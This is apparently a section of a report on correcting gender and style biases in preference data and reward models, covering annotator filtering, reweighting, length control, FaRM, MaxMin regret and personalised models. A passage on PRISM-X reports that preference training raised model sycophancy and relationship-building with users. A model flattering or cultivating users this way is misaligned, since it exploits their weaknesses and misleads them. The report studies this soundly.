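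Developers could reduce annotation costs by using AI ratings to identify clear cases and assigning fewer annotators to them. Where language models rated the two responses very differently, one person's rating picked the same winner as the full panel on 76–78% of prompts, compared with 49–52% where the models' ratings were close. A study of gender should not use fewer annotators for close pairs, since small differences in taste matter most there.

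### Filtering inconsistent annotators

Another approach is to remove annotators whose judgements seem unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted possible requests to an AI into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the harm ratings within a theme by the variance in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio of 1 means the ratings within a theme vary as much as randomly chosen ones.

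To see whether filtering annotators changed the outcome, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

These changes may not be improvements. An annotator who separates mild from severe requests within a theme has a higher ratio than one who rates them all 100, so the filter may remove careful people. Splitting the annotators at random would also change some close votes, but the researchers do not report that comparison. They call it an open question whether filtering leads to better reward models.

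Filtering could also change the gender balance. Women's ratios were 0.044 higher than men's, with a standard error of 0.024, so the true difference may be zero. But annotators varied little on this measure (the standard deviation was about 0.09), so if the estimate were exact, removing the less consistent half would exclude roughly 60% of women and 40% of men. Developers who filter annotators should check the gender balance of those who remain.

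A simpler test is to show annotators the same items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per person, and estimate that this adds 5–10% to the cost. A full check, with reworded questions, interviews and a second round one to two weeks later, adds at least 50%.

### Reweighting the annotators

If an annotator pool has too few women, developers can give women's labels more weight. They choose a target share for each gender, divide it by the actual share, and multiply each comparison's training penalty by the result for its annotator's gender.

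In the earlier invented example, 60% of women and 45% of men prefer response A, and men supply 90% of the labels. To give women and men equal influence, each woman's label gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each man's a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. This raises A's share from 46.5% to 52.5%, so A scores higher than B again.

The price is more random noise, because the result now depends heavily on a few people. The effective number of labels is

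(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If women gave 100 of 1,000 labels and reweighting raises their share to half, the effective sample size falls to 1,000² / 2,778, or about 360, where 2,778 is the sum of the squared weights. Recruiting more women would avoid this loss. Reweighting also assumes that the women in the pool resemble the women outside it.

Weighted training is well established. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies weights when training reward models on human preference data, though it does so to train specialised models from mixed sources rather than to balance demographic groups.

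### Subtracting the effect of style

Statistical style control estimates how much a feature such as length sways votes, then compares the models as if their responses did not differ in it. LMSYS (2024), the group that created Chatbot Arena, did this by adding four features to the Bradley-Terry model: length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the formula becomes

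P(A beats B) = σ(skill of A − skill of B + γ₁ × difference in length + γ₂ × difference in headings + ...)

The regression estimates the skills and the γ coefficients together, and the ranking uses only the skills. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also controls for loading time. A readability score could be another feature.

Controlling for response length needs no new labels and can change conclusions. In *PRISM-X*, by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), every extra 100 characters in a model's first response multiplied the odds that people chose it by 1.57. Two models trained on human preferences wrote longer responses than the original model, and much of their advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for length.

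But the regression cannot separate a preference for long responses from a preference for the useful information that makes them long. The same is true of readability. If good writers are both clear and accurate, controlling for readability will also remove some of the effect of accuracy.

### Training on altered pairs

Training on pairs that differ in one feature is a more direct correction. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this method to reduce reward models' preference for jargon and vagueness. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, keeping the original chosen response as the preferred one. They then trained the reward models further on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

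Correcting for length, vagueness and jargon together reduced the share of test pairs in which the models favoured the jargon version from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the 20.9% for people. For padded responses, the share fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the 33.7% for people. Scores on RewardBench dropped by only about 0.9% on average.

A model can favour jargon as often as people do and still disagree with them on individual pairs. After training, the models still disagreed with the majority on at least 35% of the jargon pairs. They would have disagreed on about 34% if they had favoured jargon at the new rate but in randomly chosen pairs. The training seems to have taught them to favour jargon less often, but not to favour it where people find it useful.

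Training against a feature can also overcorrect. The reward models already favoured lists about as often as people did, and training them against lists raised their disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3%. Developers should therefore first measure how often people prefer the feature, then aim for that rate instead of zero. For readability, the rewrites in the study described above would supply both the target rate and the training pairs.

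### Making scores equal across groups

Li and colleagues followed their audit of reward models with a correction called Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM). From the answers that language models wrote while imagining that they belonged to different groups, the team selects pairs with very different rewards. It then trains the reward model to minimise

(1 − λ) × average squared difference in reward + λ × squared change in the model's parameters

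The first term makes the scores equal, and the second keeps the model close to its original state. At λ = 0, giving every answer the same score would be a perfect solution, so λ has to be large enough to preserve the model's ability to judge quality.

The table gives the results for two reward models. The gap in agreement is the largest difference between groups for each trait, averaged over nine traits, including gender. The RewardBench figure is the average of the test's four parts.

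| Measure | Gemma-based, before | Gemma-based, after | Llama-based, before | Llama-based, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in agreement | 5.9 points | 3.4 points | 5.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Squared difference in reward | 0.534 | 0.078 | 2.671 | 0.447 |
| RewardBench | 65.4 | 60.8 | 90.9 | 82.3 |

The loss on RewardBench is large, at 7% for the Gemma-based model and 9% for the Llama-based one, and it makes the gain in fairness harder to interpret. A reward model that scored answers at random would agree with every group half the time and have no gap between groups, so a less accurate model can look fairer. Li and colleagues report better agreement for groups that the original models had served poorly, which suggests that some of the gain is real. But they chose λ by comparing results on the test data, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

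FaRM is also poorly suited to correcting an annotator-gender effect. It equalises the scores of answers written from a woman's and a man's imagined perspective, which addresses a bias in how the model treats content. Female and male annotators could still disagree about which of two ordinary answers is better.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Developers can train a model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst, instead of equalising scores. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes one such method, MaxMin. It first fits several reward models, alternating between estimating which one best explains each set of choices and refitting the models. It then trains the language model to maximise the lowest of their rewards. MaxMin infers the groups from people's choices, so it does not need data on anyone's gender, but the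 groups it finds may be unrelated to gender.

Rewards are hard to compare between groups because the Bradley-Terry model determines only differences in score, which leaves the zero point arbitrary. In the invented example, the choice of zero decides the outcome. Women score A 0.41 above B, while men score it 0.20 below. If B is set to 0 for both groups, A scores −0.20 for men, so the method always chooses B. If A is set to 0 instead, B scores −0.41 for women, so the method always chooses A.

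Regret, which is how much a group loses compared with its own favourite answer, avoids this problem. If the model gives answer A with probability q, women's regret is 0.41 × (1 − q) and men's is 0.20 × q. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens when the model gives A about two thirds of the time (q = 0.67). This still assumes that a point of reward matters equally to both groups, which cannot be established from choices alone.

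In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) use regret to protect against errors in the reward model rather than unequal treatment of groups. They found this approach less overcautious than the standard worst-case method.

A group with only a few annotators may look worst off by chance, and the model will then give great weight to their random choices.

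### Personalised models

Personalised methods try to predict what each individual prefers. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) represents each annotator's reward as a weighted mix of shared components. One component might reward detail and another warmth. The method infers the weights from each person's choices, so it doesn't need data on gender.

PRISM-X tested personalisation with the people who had supplied the training data. The researchers invited PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, held conversations with four models without knowing which was which:

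- the original Llama model
- a version trained with DPO on all PRISM participants' preferences
- a version that also learned a short numerical profile of each person from that person's ratings
- an original Llama model whose instructions described the person, using either demographic data (such as age, gender and employment) or a fuller summary of their preferences

| Model | Chosen after the first response | Rating compared with the original model (0–100 scale) |
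|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Instructions describing the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on the pooled preferences of a diverse group produced most of the benefit, and individual profiles added only 1.5 points. This is encouraging for developers who cannot personalise, although a pooled model may already treat people differently when they raise different topics.

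Models given a description of a person's demographics averaged only 52 points, compared with 59 for models given fuller summaries and 65 for models with learned profiles. Much of the shortfall arose because models with descriptions in their instructions wrote shorter responses. The demographic result suggests that systems should not apply "women's preferences" to every woman, but it comes from small models and simple instructions, and it does not isolate gender.

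Training on preferences also had the side effects of raising sycophancy by 0.50 points and attempts to build a relationship with the user by 0.63, both on scales from 1 to 10. People gave higher ratings to responses with more of both. A personalised model can therefore learn a person's weaknesses as well as their tastes.

### The privacy cost of recording gender

Researchers need to know annotators' genders to measure an annotator-gender effect or to reweight by gender. Li and colleagues acknowledge that group labels may be unavailable in practice because of privacy. Employers may also face legal limits, as OpenAI did when it selected contractors for InstructGPT.

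Publishing results by gender poses the greatest privacy risk to annotators in small groups. Anthropic's two surveyed groups of annotators included one non-binary person, so publishing average choices by gender would have revealed that person's choices. Researchers can reduce the risk by making the gender question optional, storing the answers separately from the judgements and withholding results for very small groups. However, withholding those results leaves non-binary annotators' preferences unknown.

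People also object less to methods that learn from ratings or stated preferences (average acceptability 74.2 out of 100 in PRISM-X) than to methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history (52.5). But a detailed record of someone's preferences may itself reveal their gender, so learned profiles are not anonymous.

### Error or point of view?

The case for removing a gender difference is strongest when a question has a correct answer. If women and men disagree about which response gives the right dose of a medicine, at least one group is making mistakes, and weighting the groups equally would keep those mistakes in the data. Better instructions or fact-checking would be a more sensible remedy.

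A difference can also come from the wording of the task, for example if women and men tend to understand "helpful" differently, and asking people twice would not reveal this. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should then fix the question instead of personalising the model.

Some argue for keeping the difference because disagreement often carries information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise several studies in this tradition, including work by Davani and colleagues in which models that preserved individual annotators' perspectives could outperform models trained on majority votes. Women may also notice harm that men overlook in a response about women, and removing their disagreement would make the reward model less sensitive to it.

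Leaving the labels uncorrected is not neutral either. If 90% of the people who happen to sign up as annotators are men, men get nine times as much influence as women. But gender predicts so little about individual judgements that treating the average of women's labels as "the women's view" would misrepresent many women.

Whether a difference between women's and men's judgments reflects a point of view or noise is partly an empirical question. It should count as a point of view if it persists when the same people judge again, when the instructions define the criteria and when everyone has the relevant facts. How much weight to give it is an ethical question. The options include weighting women and men equally, weighting them in proportion to a product's users, and giving extra weight to the people a response could harm.

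Developers can also train the reward model to recognise contested pairs. Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model judge each training pair ten times and calculated a margin, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous verdict. They then trained the reward model to leave a larger gap between the two scores in a unanimous pair than in a contested one. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and people's estimates of how a group would vote rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer. The test had only 150 examples, and simulated judgements may misrepresent the groups whose disagreement matters.

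A preference for easier text can also be sound or mistaken, depending on what the text leaves out and who reads it. Applying the same correction for all readers would hurt newcomers if it removed the preference, or specialists if it always rewarded easy text. Training the reward model with the user's stated reading level as an input would let it favour different answers for the two groups.
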